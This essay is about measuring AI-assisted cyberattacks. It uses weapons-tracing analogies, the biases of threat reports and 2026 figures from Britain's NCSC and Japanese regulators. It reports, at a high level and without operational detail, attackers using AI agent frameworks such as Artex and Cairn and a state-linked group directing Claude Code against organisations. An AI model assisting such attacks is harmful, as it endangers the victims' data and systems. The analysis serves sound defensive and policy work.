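One traced rifle is enough to prove that a supply route existed, but even hundreds may be a poor guide to how many weapons moved along it. Suppose a rebel group has 9,000 old rifles and 1,000 new ones, and gives the new ones to its front-line fighters. The army captures one in ten of the new rifles and one in a hundred of the old. Investigators see 100 new rifles and 90 old ones, and might conclude that a foreign supplier has recently replaced about half the group's weapons, when the true share is a tenth.

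Investigators can also work only where they are allowed in, so a country that gives them good access will seem to have more illegal weapons. Official seizure figures have the same weakness, since they rise when police search more cars. Giezendanner, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Small Arms and Light Weapons Flows and Transfer Controls*, found no single global dataset on seizures and concluded that the scale of the illicit trade is difficult to estimate.

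Serial numbers can sometimes support an estimate of a total. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians used the numbers on captured German tanks to estimate production, and German records later showed that they had been much more accurate than conventional intelligence. The simplest version of their method assumes that the factory numbers its tanks from 1 upwards and that every tank is equally likely to be captured:

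estimated production ≈ highest number found × (1 + 1 ÷ number of tanks found) − 1

If the army has captured five tanks and the highest serial number among them is 60, the factory has made an estimated 71 tanks. This estimate does not show how many of them went to any particular buyer. The method would not work on model weights, because every copy of the file is the same.

### Threat reports, warnings and incident databases

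AI companies publish reports on misuse of their own systems. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, and that a few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic could read the group's instructions to the model, so it could learn far more about how the tool was used than CAR can learn from a rifle.

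A company's reported misuse cases include only the attackers who chose its product and got caught. Suppose 100 groups misuse a closed model and its developer catches 30 of them. If 70 groups then switch to an open model, the developer will catch about 9 of the remaining 30 at the same detection rate. Its next report will show about 70 per cent fewer cases, although no group has stopped misusing AI.

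Government agencies receive reports from victims regardless of which model the attacker used, but they often publish warnings without numbers. Incident databases do publish counts. The best known, the AI Incident Database, relies mainly on news coverage and includes everything from car crashes to deepfakes, so its total is of little use for measuring dangerous capabilities. The database also probably misses most hacking done with AI, because few victims publish the details of a break-in and even fewer know whether the attacker used AI.

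### The autumn of 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), is about "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct AI models through an attack. Security professionals developed them to test defences with the owner's permission. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributes their spread among attackers to their easy availability, cheap and capable open models, and the illegal resale of access to closed models.

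The NCSC firmly links the rise to AI and names Artex as the framework it sees most often. But it gives no count, so outsiders cannot tell whether the "marked" rise was 30 per cent or tenfold.

Japan has published numbers, but its evidence about AI is much weaker. Its privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, released preliminary counts of the unauthorised access reports it received from companies. The daily rates below are calculated from the commission's monthly totals.

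| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Reports with over 1 million people affected | Reports with an unknown number affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 | 5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 | 11 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 | 15 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 | 10 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 | 57 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 | 197 |

The daily rate in October was about five times September's and nine times that of April to June. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) cites a Kyodo News figure of 1,256 reports for the whole of the previous fiscal year, compared with the 830 reports in 16 days.

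The regulator's document does not mention AI. The link comes from other sources, with varying degrees of certainty. *Double Trouble* (2026), a Nippon.com staff article, reports only that people think AI helped with many of the breaches. On 26 October, Japan's National Cybersecurity Office went further and considered it highly likely that attackers were using AI to survey and break into their targets, according to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026). An expert in ITmedia NEWS's *止まらない不正アクセス、背景にAIの“超高速攻撃”か 識者「使われていない方が不自然」* (2026) thought it unnatural to assume that the attackers were not using AI, but added that outsiders cannot establish this for any single incident.

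Investigators have found that some attacks on Japan used AI. TECH+'s *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026) reports that the security company TrendAI identified attackers who had linked 44 AI agents to automate every stage from reconnaissance to data theft. In the activity TrendAI studied, attackers had probed at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan. Akinai's *JPCERT/CC、AI侵入試験ツールを悪用した攻撃を追加 相次ぐ不正アクセスの注意喚起* (2026) reports that JPCERT/CC, which coordinates the country's response to computer attacks, also confirmed attempted attacks with Cairn. Cairn is one of the frameworks the NCSC names, so attackers in both countries seem to be using some of the same tools. These findings make the general suspicion more credible, but they cover only a small part of the 830 reports.

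### No serial number

Code written by an AI model has no serial number that identifies the model. A skilled person or any of several models could have written the same code. Speed and persistence in an attack suggest automation, but hackers used automatic scanners long before they had language models.

An investigator who recognises the attack software may still not learn which model directed it. A framework such as Artex is separate from the model, and the NCSC's account suggests that attackers pair frameworks with open models or with resold access to closed ones. Identifying Artex therefore does not show whether the model came from a Chinese developer that published its weights or from an American company whose customer dishonestly resold access.

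The developer of a closed model may have a record of an attack, but only of the part that ran on its own system. An attacker could plan with one company's model, write the code with another's and run the attack with an open one, and each company would see requests that looked fairly harmless. Resellers make tracing harder, since the developer's logs lead to the reseller's account rather than the attacker's. If the attacker runs an open model on private hardware, no outside company has any logs. Investigators then depend on the attacker's mistakes, such as leaving the instructions on an unprotected server.

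Like captured rifles, the cases that investigators find are not typical. The NCSC considers the current frameworks easy to detect but warns that future ones may be harder to detect. If skilled groups already use such tools, the known cases overrepresent less skilled attackers. A switch to tools that are harder to detect would look like a decline in AI-assisted attacks.

### More attacks or more reports

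The number of reports depends on several things besides the number of attacks:

reports = attacks × share that victims detect × share of those they report × reports per attack

Each of the last three can rise without any growth in misuse. In Japan, detection probably rose in October. A minister warned the public about data theft on 6 October, ministries met on 8 October, and the government issued an alert to businesses the next day. The alert told them to check their access logs, according to *国家サイバー統括室、不正アクセスによる漏えい事案受け注意喚起* (Hayashi, 2026). A company that did so might have found a break-in from August. The regulator dates each case by when it received the first report, so that break-in would count towards October.

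The number of reports per attack may also have risen. When a company's contractor suffers a breach, both may report it. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) says that an attack on one service, Plaid's KARTE, on 13 November led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies. If each company had filed a report, that attack would have added more to the regulator's total than all the reports from April to mid-October. A private survey in the same article counted only 237 cases in all of November, 52 of them at cloud service providers. The survey and the regulator evidently use different units, so the drop from 830 to 237 is not evidence that attacks slowed.

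Suppose that between September and October the share of attacks that victims detected rose from 40 to 60 per cent, and the average number of reports per detected attack rose from 1 to 1.5. Together these changes would multiply the number of reports by 2.25. Attacks would then need to only a little more than double to produce the fivefold rise in daily reports.

Changes in detection and reporting probably don't explain the whole increase. Reports had been rising since June, well before the October alerts. Breaches affecting more than a million people, which are harder to overlook or hide than small ones, also rose from 5 in all of September to 22 in the first 16 days of October. One attack on a shared provider could account for several of these, and the 197 reports with an unknown number of victims may change the counts. Still, attacks on Japanese companies almost certainly increased, though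 perhaps by much less than fivefold.

Measuring the growth in AI-assisted attacks would also require monthly figures for the share of attackers who used AI, and nobody has published these. Investigators who have just heard of Artex will look for it and find cases they would have missed in the spring, so the NCSC's "marked rise" could partly reflect more searching. A fairer comparison would use the same methods to examine a random sample of old and new incidents, if the victims had kept their logs.

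### From availability to use

Traces can show whether the spread of a capability has led to its use, which no count of chips or downloads can do. The NCSC's report is evidence that attackers are using cheap open models and resold access. It also helps with a question that measurements of capability lag leave open, which is whether attackers have reached the level of Mythos Preview. The British rise began in September, the earliest month in which Strait's forecast had open models matching Mythos Preview, but it seems to come from making ordinary attacks faster and cheaper, for which a much weaker model might be enough. The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

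Such evidence arrives late. On 3 November the head of the NCSC warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that software companies were discovering many more flaws, but experts had not yet seen an increase in attackers exploiting them. Three weeks later the NCSC reported a rise that had begun in September. The two statements may refer to somewhat different things, but a government that waited for public confirmation would have lost almost three months, about half of a six-month capability lag.

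For rare catastrophes, such as a biological attack that kills thousands of people, a count of past events is a poor guide to the risk. Suppose that AI models have been capable enough to help for three years and no such attack has happened. Even if the risk had been constant, this would rule out only rates above about one attack a year, with 95 per cent confidence. An average of one attack every five years would be disastrous, but there would still be a better than even chance of seeing none in three years. The risk is also unlikely to be constant, because newer models may provide help that older ones could not.
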